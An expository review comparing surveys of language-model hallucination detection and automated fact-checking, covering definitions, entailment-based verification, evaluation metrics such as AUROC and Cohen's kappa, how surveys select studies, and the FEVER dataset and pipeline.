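# Surveys of hallucination detection and claim-level fact verification

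## What hallucination detection and fact verification are

Hallucination detection is the automatic search for errors in text written by a language model. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a passage word by word, and its sentences tend to be fluent whether or not they are true. Researchers call its output a hallucination when it is false or when the source it should be based on does not support it. A detector is any program that flags or scores such output.

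Fact verification starts with a claim, which is a single statement that can be true or false. The claim may come from a politician, a newspaper, an anonymous account or a language model. A person or program gathers evidence and decides whether it supports the claim.

### Two tasks with separate origins

The idea of fact verification comes from journalism. *Automated Fact Checking* (2018), a survey of the early work, adopts the newsroom definition of fact-checking as assessing whether a claim in speech or writing is true. People need time to research a claim, understand its context and reason about what the evidence implies. Automation was meant to reduce that time as demand for checks on online content grew. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) gives much the same motive, and lists automatically produced content alongside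 what users write as a cause of misinformation.

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) organises the literature by the sequence of steps the field has settled on. A system picks out claims, retrieves evidence, predicts a verdict and, in more ambitious versions, writes a justification. The verdict is usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) notes that researchers assume the evidence documents are factual. A verifier therefore measures whether a claim agrees with the evidence, which shows whether the claim is true only as far as the evidence is sound.

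Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where it first had a positive meaning. Programs "hallucinated" useful detail when they sharpened a coarse image or filled in a missing patch. Later authors used the word for image captions that mentioned objects absent from the picture, and researchers in text generation used it for output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to the input. Their systems summarised articles, translated sentences or turned tables of basketball statistics into match reports. These researchers could compare the output with the input, so they did not need to search for evidence as fact-checkers do.

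When a user asks a chat model a question without attaching a document, researchers have no source text to compare the answer against. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reports that usage changed in response, with recent work on large language models using "hallucination" for non-factual statements and unverifiable inventions. Detecting these often requires outside evidence, which the fact-checking community had spent years building tools to find. Both communities now split long texts into claims, look for evidence, and use the same kind of model to compare the claims with the evidence.

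Hallucination detection differs from fact-checking in that researchers can examine the source of a claim directly. They can ask a language model the same question many times and count the different answers, or inspect its internal activations, neither of which a fact-checker can do with a politician. Several families of detectors rely on this access and consult no external evidence.

### Factual correctness and faithfulness

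A statement is factually correct if it agrees with the facts of the world, and faithful if a given source or reference answer supports it, whether or not that source is right. The literature has not always distinguished the two. Ji and colleagues explain that the difference depends on what an author counts as "the fact". Some authors count the input document as the fact, which makes the two terms synonymous. Others use world knowledge, and Ji and colleagues do the same to preserve a useful distinction.

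A summary can be faithful to its source or factually true without being both. A summary of an outdated article can faithfully repeat a figure that is no longer true. A summariser that silently corrects a misprinted date writes a true sentence that its source does not support.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study of systems that summarize a BBC news article in one sentence, gives a real example of the second kind. One article covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London but did not mention the year of the election. The journalist's own summary and one model's summary both added the correct year, 2016. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination, meaning true information that the document does not contain. The model's summary also named a Conservative MP, "Zac Goldwin", who does not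 exist. A check against the article alone would have flagged both the year and the name.

Maynez and colleagues think a summariser may add information that is not in the source document, provided that the result is factual with respect to the document and the relevant background knowledge, though they concede that the research community has no agreed position. Whether such additions are acceptable seems to depend on the task. Ji and colleagues report very low tolerance for unsupported content in summarisation and in reports written from data, and more tolerance in open conversation, where a system should also be engaging. For example, a doctor who reads a summary of a patient's form wants to know what is on the form, while somebody who asks a chatbot about a novel is unlikely to object to a correct publication date.

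### Contradicting the source and going beyond it

An older taxonomy divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something that can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. Ji and colleagues illustrate both with news articles on vaccines. One article dates the US approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, so a summary that dates it to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. Another passage mentions that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun but doesn't name a country. A summary that says China has started trials contains an extrinsic hallucination, because the claim can't be checked against the passage.

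*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that intrinsic errors are often easier to detect than extrinsic ones. If a document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and its summary places it in Rome, a detector can find the error by comparing the two texts. If a summary of an article about Paris adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest, the comparison shows only that the article doesn't mention this. The detector needs another source to establish that the claim is false.

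This limitation did little harm in the early systems. Maynez and colleagues took 500 articles, each with four machine summaries and one human summary, and had three trained annotators mark the unsupported spans in every summary. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were erroneous, so information missing from the source could usually be treated as false.

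There is little reason to expect that a lack of support in the source will remain a reliable sign of factual error. In the same study, the models trained on large amounts of general text before their training on summaries had the highest share of extrinsic hallucinations that were factual. A model with more knowledge of the world can add more true information. Today's models have far more of this knowledge than the systems of 2020, so an unsupported addition is weaker evidence of error than it used to be.

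### Two formal criteria and a hard case

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) turn the distinction into two exact rules for question answering, where a dataset supplies each question with one or more short reference answers. In the rules below, *a* is the model's answer, *R* is the set of references, and *c* is any single claim in the answer.

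- The answer is **unfaithful** if it contains at least one claim *c* that *R* does not entail, that is, for which *R* provides insufficient evidence.
- The answer is **factually wrong** if it contains at least one claim *c* that *R* contradicts, or at least one claim *c* that is both specific enough to verify and false.

A specific claim here states something like a date, a name, a number or a place. The number of claims counted as hallucinations depends on whether the definition includes every claim the reference does not entail or only those it contradicts. A reference contradicts few claims but fails to entail many, and a two-word reference entails almost nothing.

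Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein* and the reference answer is "Mary Shelley". The novel appeared in 1818. Four possible answers show how the rules apply.

| Answer | Unfaithful? | Factually wrong? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary Shelley" | No | No | The answer matches the reference |
| "Mary Shelley, in 1790" | Yes | Yes | The reference has no date, and the date is false |
| "Percy Shelley" | Yes | Yes | The name conflicts with the reference |
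| "Mary Shelley, who published it in 1818" | Yes | No | The reference has no date, but the date is true |

The criteria give different labels only for the last answer. For a reader who wants to learn something, it is the best of the four, but the first rule gives it the same label as "Percy Shelley". A real example comes from Valjakka and colleagues. When asked for J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, one of the models they tested gave the reference answer, *The Catcher in the Rye*, and added that it was published in 1951, along with some of the plot. Human annotators accepted the answer, but a language model instructed to apply the faithfulness rule labelled it a hallucination.

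If the reference is true, every factually wrong answer is also unfaithful, because a true reference cannot entail a false claim. But an answer can be unfaithful without being factually wrong if it adds a true detail, such as the date 1818, or a remark too vague to verify. For example, "Mary Shelley, a writer of rare imagination" is unfaithful to the two-word reference but contains no specific falsehood. In short-answer datasets with accurate references, the faithfulness rule can therefore only add to the number of answers labeled as hallucinations.

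Both rules apply to the whole answer. An answer with a correct name still fails if it gives a wrong date three sentences later, so a long answer has more chances to fail than a short one. Valjakka and colleagues do not count a refusal such as "I am not sure" as a hallucination because it makes no claim about the novel, although it may be useless to the person who asked. The criteria measure error, so measuring helpfulness requires a different test.

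The second rule depends on both the reference and the facts of the world. The study's annotators consulted the reference first and went to outside sources only where it left a claim unresolved. This is a sensible way to save labour, but an error in the dataset can pass into the labels. If the dataset wrongly gives "Percy Shelley", for example, the correct answer, "Mary Shelley", contradicts the reference and is labelled factually wrong.

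Valjakka and colleagues object to faithfulness as a criterion only for question answering where the stated aim is factual correctness. For summaries, and for systems that retrieve documents and answer from them, designers often want to measure whether the source supports the output. Problems arise when a dataset's labels follow one criterion, faithfulness or factual correctness, and its users believe they follow the other.

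### Where the surveys draw the lines

The main surveys of hallucination agree more on terms than on what those terms cover. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) give the example of a model asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the reference answer. If the model names the right author but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, the addition is an extrinsic hallucination. Alansari and Luqman classify it this way even though they acknowledge that it may well be accurate. Yet they define hallucination generally as text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence", and an accurate date would not meet that definition once someone found a source confirming it.

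Alansari and Luqman also present a second scheme, credited to a survey by Huang and colleagues, that divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness errors. A factuality hallucination conflicts with known facts (the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah) or invents something that nobody can verify (a woman who travelled to Mars in 2022). A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction or the supplied text, or breaks the logic of the response itself. This notion of faithfulness is broader than support by a source. A model that ignores a request to translate a sentence may write nothing unsupported, and their example of broken logic, 5+5x5 = 50, is false regardless of any source.

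The categories are hard to keep separate even in the examples. To illustrate a departure from the supplied text, Alansari and Luqman imagine a passage that names Leonardo da Vinci as the painter of the *Mona Lisa* and a model that dates the painting to the 17th century. The passage contains no date, so seeing a conflict requires the outside knowledge that Leonardo died in 1519. By the older definitions, the date is an extrinsic addition that happens to be false.

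*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by what the output conflicts with: the user's input, text the model generated earlier, or established world knowledge. "Percy Shelley" belongs in the last group. The answer with the date 1818 belongs in none of them, so it is not a hallucination under this division or under the factual-correctness rule.

Papers apply the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" least consistently when there is no source document. Suppose a chatbot gives the earlier wrong answer, "Percy Shelley", to a question with no document attached. Ji and colleagues observe that work on generated answers mostly treats world knowledge as the source, which makes the reply an intrinsic error. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* cites a finding that intrinsic hallucinations are rare in models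 such as ChatGPT and concentrates on extrinsic ones, so the same reply would have to count as extrinsic there. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as text that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. The true date, 1818, meets only the second condition, so it is not an extrinsic hallucination under this definition. But people outside the company that built a model can seldom inspect its training data, so they could not check the first condition.

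To interpret a hallucination rate in this literature, a reader therefore needs to know what the researchers compared the text with, and whether they counted all unsupported statements as hallucinations or only false ones. Readers often can't tell this from the category's name.

### Entailment models, AUROC and Cohen's kappa

An entailment model, also known as a natural language inference (NLI) model, usually compares the claim with the source. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If the premise is "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*" and the hypothesis is "Percy Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*", a good model might return probabilities of 0.02 for implication, 0.95 for contradiction and 0.03 for neither.

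These outcomes correspond to the fact-checker's verdicts of supported, refuted and not enough information, which is the main reason the two fields can share tools. Valjakka and colleagues, for instance, test an entailment model whose training data include FEVER, a fact-verification dataset from 2018. They use the reference as the premise and the model's answer as the hypothesis, and they label the answer a hallucination if the probability that the reference entails it is below 0.5. In earlier work on summaries, Maynez and colleagues found that entailment matched human judgments of faithfulness more closely than ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text. ROUGE gave a respectable score to a summary about the election of a fictitious "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith".

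An entailment model, however, can only check a claim against the information in its premise. If the premise is just "Mary Shelley", even a better model could not confirm or rule out 1790 or 1818 as the date until someone supplied a text that contains it.

Detectors usually return a score rather than a yes or no, and researchers commonly summarise the quality of the scores with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a random right one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives the four *Frankenstein* answers, in table order, suspicion scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. Under the factual-correctness rule, two answers are wrong and two are right. The wrong answer scores higher in all four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 1.0. Under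 the faithfulness rule, only the first answer is right. The wrong answer then scores higher in two of the three pairs, so the same suspicion scores give an AUROC of 0.67.

Because so much depends on the labels, researchers check them by having two people, or a person and a program, label the same items. Two labellers will often agree by chance, so raw agreement is a poor guide, and researchers use Cohen's kappa to correct for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance from how often each labeller uses each label, then kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the two human annotators agreed on 271 of 300 answers (90.3%) with a kappa of 0.808, which implies a chance agreement of about 50%.

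The same 90.3% agreement would be no better than chance in a collection where hallucinations are rare. If both annotators applied the hallucination label to just 5% of the answers, they would agree on 90.5% of them by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), and kappa would be slightly below zero.

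## The surveys and how they select their studies

More than a dozen surveys, falling roughly into four families, give an overview of detectors. A detector that gets several pages in one survey may be missing from another, often because the authors used different search terms or defined the subject differently.

### Four families of surveys

The oldest group of surveys covers fact-checking. *Automated Fact Checking* (2018) and the 2021 survey by Guo and colleagues appeared before chat models came into wide use, and they describe systems for checking claims made by people. Dmonte and colleagues later surveyed claim verification with large language models. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) is broader, covering every stage at which a fact-checking system can use a text-generating model, from picking out claims to producing artificial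 training data. Its current version reviews 199 papers. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) also belongs to this group, although its title suggests a survey of hallucination.

General hallucination surveys discuss detection alongside the causes of hallucination and ways to reduce it. Early examples are the surveys by Ji et al., Zhang et al. and Huang et al., and a later one is by Alansari and Luqman. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) adds a mathematical account of why hallucinations arise. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) organises the subject by the stages of a model's life cycle: data, training, and inference (when the finished model answers questions).

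A third group of surveys covers uncertainty. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways to measure how unsure a model is, with applications from chatbots to robots. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on question answering and includes its own tests of several methods.

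The newest family of surveys covers only detection. In the workshop paper *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (2026), Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis look for detectors that do not need a source document. In *Mycelium* (2026), Belikova and Rykov study detectors together with benchmarks, the labelled test sets that researchers use to compare detectors.

In the table below, a dash means that the authors do not state a fixed set of studies or a search procedure at the start.

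| Survey | Date | Scope | Studies selected | Stated search | Own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vykopal and colleagues | 2024, later revised | Language models in fact-checking | 199 | Two libraries, a competition series, citations | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | 2025 | Fact-checking with language models | 64 | Four databases | No |
| Alansari and Luqman | 2025 | Causes, detection, mitigation | – | – | No |
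| Li and colleagues | 2025 | Theory, causes, detection, mitigation | – | – | No |
| Lamba and colleagues | 2026 | Hallucination across the life cycle | 30 | Four databases, reference lists | No |
| Shorinwa and colleagues | 2024 | Uncertainty in language models | – | – | No |
| Kang and colleagues | 2025 | Uncertainty as a detector | – | – | Yes, on uncertainty methods |
| Bestetti and colleagues | 2026 | Detection without source documents | 50 | Four libraries | No |
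| Belikova and Rykov | 2026 | Detectors and benchmarks | – | – | Yes, on scoring marked passages |

Many surveys include a table comparing them with earlier surveys, but these tables are a poor guide to what each survey covers. Rahman and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Lamba and colleagues, and Alansari and Luqman each choose the criteria and credit their own survey with meeting all of them. Lamba and colleagues, for example, list 13 aspects of the subject and credit none of the ten earlier surveys with covering more than six. The tables also contradict one another. Li and colleagues credit a survey by Tonmoy and colleagues with covering detection, while Lamba and colleagues give it no marks for detection.

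### Narrative surveys and systematic reviews

A narrative survey gives an account of a field based on the papers its authors consider important, and it need not record how they found them. The surveys by Alansari and Luqman and by Li and colleagues are of this kind. Authors who know a field well can bring together papers that use different terms for the same idea, some of which a keyword search might miss. But if a paper is missing, the reader can't tell whether it was rejected or never found.

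In a systematic review, the reviewers choose the question, databases, search terms and inclusion rules in advance, then report how many papers remain after each round of screening. Another team should be able to repeat the search and get a similar list. Many reviewers follow PRISMA, a standard for reporting these steps, which includes a flow diagram of the counts. PRISMA makes a selection easier to inspect, but a well-reported review can still rely on weak studies.

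Vykopal and colleagues used PRISMA. They searched the ACL Anthology and the ACM Digital Library, two archives of computing research, with separate keywords for each fact-checking task. They added papers from CheckThat!, a series of fact-checking competitions. They then followed citations in both directions from the papers they had found, which can recover papers that the keywords miss.

The search by Bestetti and colleagues relied more on exact wording. On 7 October 2025 they searched four digital libraries for records that contained both a term for language models and one of a few phrases, such as "hallucination detection" or "fact-checking". They accepted only peer-reviewed work and kept 50 of the 748 records they found after screening titles, then abstracts, then quality.

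Surprisingly, their list omits *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 *Nature* paper about measuring how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. It also omits the 2023 paper on FActScore, a well-known method for splitting a text into claims and checking each one. Belikova and Rykov discuss both. The search terms may have missed these papers because the *Nature* paper's title has "detecting hallucinations" instead of "hallucination detection", and the FActScore paper's title refers to "factual precision".

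Seven of the 50 studies that Bestetti and colleagues review are entries to a single 2024 competition called SHROOM. When they count how many studies use each technique, a competition entry counts as much as any other paper. Their totals therefore reflect what researchers published under certain keywords, and are weaker evidence of which techniques matter most.

The inclusion rules are also hard for readers to apply. One requires a study to help answer "both research questions", but the paper states only one. Another excludes methods that need a source document, yet the final list includes FactAlign and GraphEval, which compare a model's output with a supplied text. Bestetti and colleagues acknowledge that some cases were ambiguous and that one author carried out the review with guidance from the other two.

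Lamba and colleagues excluded an unusually large share of articles because they could not obtain the full text. Of 157 articles, 112 passed a first screening by title and abstract. They then removed seven duplicates, five articles because of their language and 58, more than half of the 112, because the full text was unavailable. They assessed the remaining 42 and kept 30. They do not explain why so many texts were unavailable, although one of their four sources was arXiv, a free archive of research papers.

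### How Rahman and colleagues reached 64 studies

The selection by Rahman and colleagues shows how much a review's rules can shape its findings. They searched for work from January 2021 to mid-September 2025 and retrieved the following numbers of records:

| Database | Records |
|---|---|
| arXiv | 9,180 |
| Scopus | 3,270 |
| Web of Science | 1,235 |
| OpenReview | about 1,000 |
| Total | 14,685 |

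The total greatly overstates the number of papers. arXiv does not handle long queries well, so Rahman and colleagues searched it for one keyword at a time and added up the results, counting each paper once for every keyword it matched. They acknowledge that this inflated the total. The total is also less exact than it looks, because the OpenReview figure is rounded.

The search was also very broad. One alternative in the Scopus and Web of Science query required only the terms "RAG" and "LLM". It therefore matched papers on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents before it answers, even if they had nothing to do with fact-checking.

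Rahman and colleagues then removed duplicates, screened titles and abstracts, and assessed full texts, which left 64 articles, or 0.4% of the records. This percentage is a poor measure of how strict they were, because they do not report in the text how many distinct papers they started with, and many of the records were probably irrelevant.

Rahman and colleagues' most consequential rule was to keep only studies that used language models to verify external claims or factual content. They excluded work that "solely analyzed hallucinations or internal factual consistency". Their query had included "hallucination detection", so they searched for papers that this rule would largely remove.

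Suppose a chatbot says that Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1790. One research team builds a program that uses a language model to look up the date and compare it with the chatbot's answer. Another asks the chatbot the same question ten times and flags the date because it keeps changing. Both methods can catch the error, but only the first team's study clearly fits the rule. The rule would also exclude a study of a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of error in the model's internal activations.

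Only 11 of the 50 studies in the review by Bestetti and colleagues describe detectors that retrieve outside knowledge. Most of the other 39 would probably fail the test that Rahman and colleagues applied. The requirement that a study use a language model also excludes many of the older fact-checking systems, which relied on smaller models trained for the task.

These limits are reasonable for a review of fact-checking with language models, but they restrict what its findings can show. For instance, Rahman and colleagues conclude that validated external evidence is important. The studies they selected can show how systems use such evidence, but not whether those systems outperform detectors that work without it, because the rule excluded studies devoted to such detectors.

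Other surveys describe the review in conflicting ways. Vykopal and colleagues call it "predominantly concerned with hallucination detection and mitigation", whereas Alansari and Luqman present it as a review of fact-checking and factuality evaluation. The second description fits the review's selection rule better. The first may reflect the review's title and its attention to how hallucinations affect fact-checking systems.

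### One detector under several headings

Surveys also differ in how they group the methods they cover. Fact-checking surveys group them by the steps of a fact-check, so a detector that retrieves no evidence does not fit naturally into any group.

Bestetti and colleagues first classify detectors by the access they need. They count 16 white-box methods, which use a model's internal activations or the probabilities it assigns to words, and 34 black-box methods, which need only the text. Belikova and Rykov also begin with access, then sort detectors by the signal they use and by whether they score a whole response, a passage or a single claim. Alansari and Luqman sort detectors into five groups: retrieval, uncertainty, embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), trained classifiers, and self-consistency. Lamba and colleagues use their three life-cycle stages.

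SelfCheckGPT, a detector that Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, shows how far these schemes diverge. It samples several new answers to the same prompt from a model and checks whether they agree with the original. The answers should be similar if the model knows the fact, but are likely to vary if it is inventing one. The next table shows where four surveys place SelfCheckGPT and Lookback Lens, a 2024 detector that compares how much a model attends to the text it was given with how much it attends to the text it has just written.

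| Survey | SelfCheckGPT | Lookback Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Alansari and Luqman | Self-consistency | Uncertainty, based on structure |
| Bestetti and colleagues | Black-box, language model as judge | White-box, internal states |
| Belikova and Rykov | Black-box, uncertainty from samples | White-box, probe on attention |
| Lamba and colleagues | Inference stage: confidence estimation, and also fact-checking | – |

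Some of these differences are matters of emphasis. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing the answers, including word statistics, an entailment model and prompting a language model to judge. Bestetti and colleagues' label describes only the prompting method well.

The line between self-consistency and uncertainty is harder to defend. Alansari and Luqman classify SelfCheckGPT as a self-consistency method and semantic entropy, the method in the *Nature* paper, as an uncertainty method, but both sample several answers and treat disagreement as a sign of possible hallucination. Belikova and Rykov count both as measures of uncertainty, and Kang and colleagues also include consistency checks across several outputs among ways to quantify uncertainty. The term "uncertainty methods" therefore covers different sets of detectors in different surveys.

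Lamba and colleagues misclassify SelfCheckGPT in their table of mitigation techniques, which is meant for methods that reduce or correct hallucinations. The table lists it under fact-checking, which the accompanying text explains as comparison with authoritative outside sources, but SelfCheckGPT uses no such sources. Their chapter on detection cites the paper for confidence estimation, which is defensible.

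The surveys also disagree about whether Lookback Lens needs labelled data. Alansari and Luqman call it unsupervised and say it needs none. Belikova and Rykov list it as a probe, which normally means a classifier trained on labelled examples.

How a survey defines its categories also affects its totals. Bestetti and colleagues report that using a language model as a judge is the most common detection technique, appearing in 17 of their 50 studies. Of those 17, three are self-consistency methods such as SelfCheckGPT, two systematically alter the question and check whether the answer changes as it should, and two use a language model only to prepare training data for a different detector. Without these seven, the total falls to ten. Five of the original 17 are entries to the SHROOM competition.

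### Which surveys weigh the evidence

Few of these surveys assess, study by study, which results readers should trust. Only Bestetti and colleagues describe a separate quality assessment with a minimum standard, but they do not print the criteria or the threshold, so a reader can't judge what the assessment excluded. They give equal weight to every study that passed.

Rahman and colleagues discuss quality mainly in terms of where studies are published. They note that prominent conferences and journals usually have stricter peer review, and that specialist journals publish useful work that those venues may overlook. Both points are fair, but a reader can't determine from the venue whether a particular experiment used sound labels or a large enough sample.

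Lamba and colleagues state that they recorded the strength of the evidence for each study. Their tables list limitations but no grades for strength of evidence. For each technique, the tables give a "key quantitative outcome" copied from one paper. These outcomes can't be ranked against one another because they measure different things. For example, one row gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred a model's answers, while another gives the accuracy of a question-answering system.

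Some of the evidence in that survey is only distantly related to language. Lamba and colleagues say that adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately misleading inputs, can prevent hallucination. In support, they cite an accuracy of 89.3% from experiments on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, though they concede that the result may not carry over fully to text. For the claim that attention patterns reveal unstable training, they cite *Hallucination Improves the Performance of Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, whose title uses "hallucination" in the older, positive sense from computer vision.

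Alansari and Luqman assess detectors by group. They warn, for example, that self-consistency fails when a model repeats the same error in every sample, and that retrieval depends on the quality of the documents it finds. These warnings are useful, but the survey's summary table mostly repeats the scores each paper reported. In the column for WikiBio, a test set of machine-written biographies, an AUROC of 80.3 appears near an F1 score of 89.8. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are errors with the share of errors that the detector flags. Alansari and Luqman label the measure used for each score, but the higher number does not mean that its detector is better.

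Belikova and Rykov avoid such a ranking because they consider scores from different benchmarks comparable only under narrow conditions. Kang and colleagues run a selection of uncertainty methods themselves, using several language models and established question-answering datasets.

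## Claims, evidence and verdicts in the FEVER tradition

Researchers developed many of the steps of automated fact-checking on one dataset, FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification). Earlier datasets were too small or lacked usable evidence. A 2017 competition had only 300 claims, for example, and a dataset of about 12,800 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact contained no machine-readable evidence.

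### Building the dataset

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) got around this shortage in *FEVER* by paying people to write claims. They sampled sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages in a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. Annotators turned each sentence into short claims about the page's subject. They could also draw on the opening sentences of linked pages, so that the claims would not be mere paraphrases.

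The annotators then altered the claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, making them more general or more specific, or replacing a person, thing or relation with a similar or dissimilar one. Some changes kept a true claim true, while others made it false or impossible to check. The finished dataset has 185,445 claims, averaging about nine words each.

In a separate round, annotators gave each claim one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. They knew which page the claim came from, but not which sentence. For the first two verdicts, they also selected the sentences that justified their choice. "Not enough information" meant that nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim, although the guidelines advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on each one.

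Five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, a measure that extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators. The weak point was incomplete evidence. Expert annotators searched Wikipedia for every usable sentence with no time limit, and the regular annotators had found only 72% of what the experts found. A system can therefore retrieve a good sentence and get no credit for it.

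### One claim through the three steps

Thorne and colleagues also built a first system, which works in three steps. One of their examples is the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States.

To retrieve documents, the system compares the words and word pairs in the claim with those on every Wikipedia page, giving more weight to rare terms, and keeps the five closest pages. For this claim, it needs the page on the 1992 Los Angeles riots, which gives their other name and places them in Los Angeles County, and the county's own page, which gives its rank by population. The claim never mentions Los Angeles, so the county page has to match the claim on phrases such as "populous county".

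**Sentence retrieval.** The system ranks the sentences on those five pages in a similar way and keeps the top five. These should include the sentence giving the location of the riots and the one stating that the county is the most populous in the country.

In the verification step, an entailment model takes the five sentences together as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. If both key sentences are present, the premise implies the claim, so the verdict should be "supported". If the sentence about population is missing, the verdict should be "not enough information", because the premise doesn't give the county's size.

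The FEVER score gives a system one point for a claim only if its verdict is right and the sentences it returns include at least one complete set of annotated evidence. A system that answers "supported" for the riots claim but returns only the sentence about their location scores zero. Claims labelled "not enough information" have no annotated evidence, so a system gets the point for the right verdict alone.

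The first system scored 31.87% with the evidence requirement and 50.91% when Thorne and colleagues ignored it. The lower score is below the 33.33% that a program would get by always answering "not enough information", since the test set has equal numbers of the three verdicts.

Most of the system's errors arose before the verification step. On the development set, the five retrieved pages contained complete evidence for 55% of the claims that needed it, and the five selected sentences contained it for 44%. When Thorne and colleagues supplied the correct sentences, the same entailment model gave the right verdict for 81% of claims. They examined 961 of the system's failures by hand. In 58% of them the system had found no correct evidence, and in 14% the entailment model had misjudged suitable evidence.

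The entailment model needed training examples for the third verdict, insufficient evidence, but the annotators had selected no sentences for those claims. Thorne and colleagues tried substituting either a random Wikipedia sentence or a sentence from the page closest to the claim. Training on random sentences gave better results when they tested the entailment model alone (88% against 81%), but worse results in the full system (24% against 33%). In real use the retriever returns sentences that are on topic but uninformative, and a model trained on random sentences tends to treat them as proof.

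Other teams improved on these results within months. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports on a competition with 23 teams, most of which kept the three steps. The best system chose the right verdict for 68.21% of claims and had a FEVER score of 64.21%. The two figures are close because the system usually had proper evidence when its verdict was right.

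After the competition, volunteers checked evidence that the systems had returned for 618 claims. They found that 87 claims labelled "not enough information" could be supported or refuted. The organisers had picked claims that systems got wrong, so this is not an error rate for the whole dataset. But the result suggests that the label sometimes meant only that an annotator had not found the evidence in the time available.

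### How the surveys generalised the steps

In *Automated Fact Checking*, Thorne and Vlachos compared systems by their input, output and evidence, and argued that evidence was the most important difference. Some systems of the time judged a claim by its wording alone or added details about the speaker, such as how often fact-checkers had rated that person's claims false. Such a system gives the same answer whatever the facts are. Others matched a new claim against earlier fact-checks, which works only for claims that somebody has already checked.

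A third group consulted databases of facts, either looking a fact up or estimating its plausibility from related entries. Thorne and Vlachos point out that an implausible fact can still be true, and that improbable but believable claims are the most likely to spread. Systems that retrieve text, as in FEVER, come closer to what journalists do, but Thorne and Vlachos consider a FEVER verdict a complete fact-check only if Wikipedia is taken to contain all world knowledge. Journalists also assess whether a source is trustworthy, which automated systems rarely do.

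*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* extended the sequence at both ends. Later authors often describe its framework as four stages: claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. Guo and colleagues themselves count three, because they treat the verdict and its justification as two parts of claim verification. They did not make justification a separate stage because in some systems, such as those based on logical rules, the steps that produce the verdict also explain it.

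Claim detection selects which claims to check. One common test is whether the public would want to know if a claim is true, which depends on the time and the audience. Another is whether evidence could show the claim to be true or false. "I woke up at 7 am today" fails the second test because no one could collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful" fails because it is an opinion.

A justification must explain how the evidence leads to the verdict, including any assumptions, which a list of retrieved sentences does not do. Guo and colleagues give an example from a 2020 presidential debate, in which Donald Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had brought back none. PolitiFact rated this false. It put Trump's gain before the pandemic at about 450,000 jobs and the gain under Obama and Biden, counted from the recovery after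 the Great Recession, at 916,000. The second figure depends on the starting point, so readers need to know why PolitiFact chose it. FEVER claims seldom involve decisions of this kind.

### Hard cases for a verdict

Some claims do not fit FEVER's three verdicts well, partly because it is hard to decide what follows from missing evidence. Suppose the claim is "Shakira is Canadian" and Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer. Under the FEVER guidelines, the verdict is "not enough information", because people can hold two citizenships. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) considered that verdict unnatural. In *FEVEROUS*, a successor to FEVER, they had annotators ask themselves whether the claim would have misled them and, if so, mark it "refuted". The same claim and evidence therefore have different correct answers in the two datasets, and a model trained on one would lose points on such claims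 in the other.

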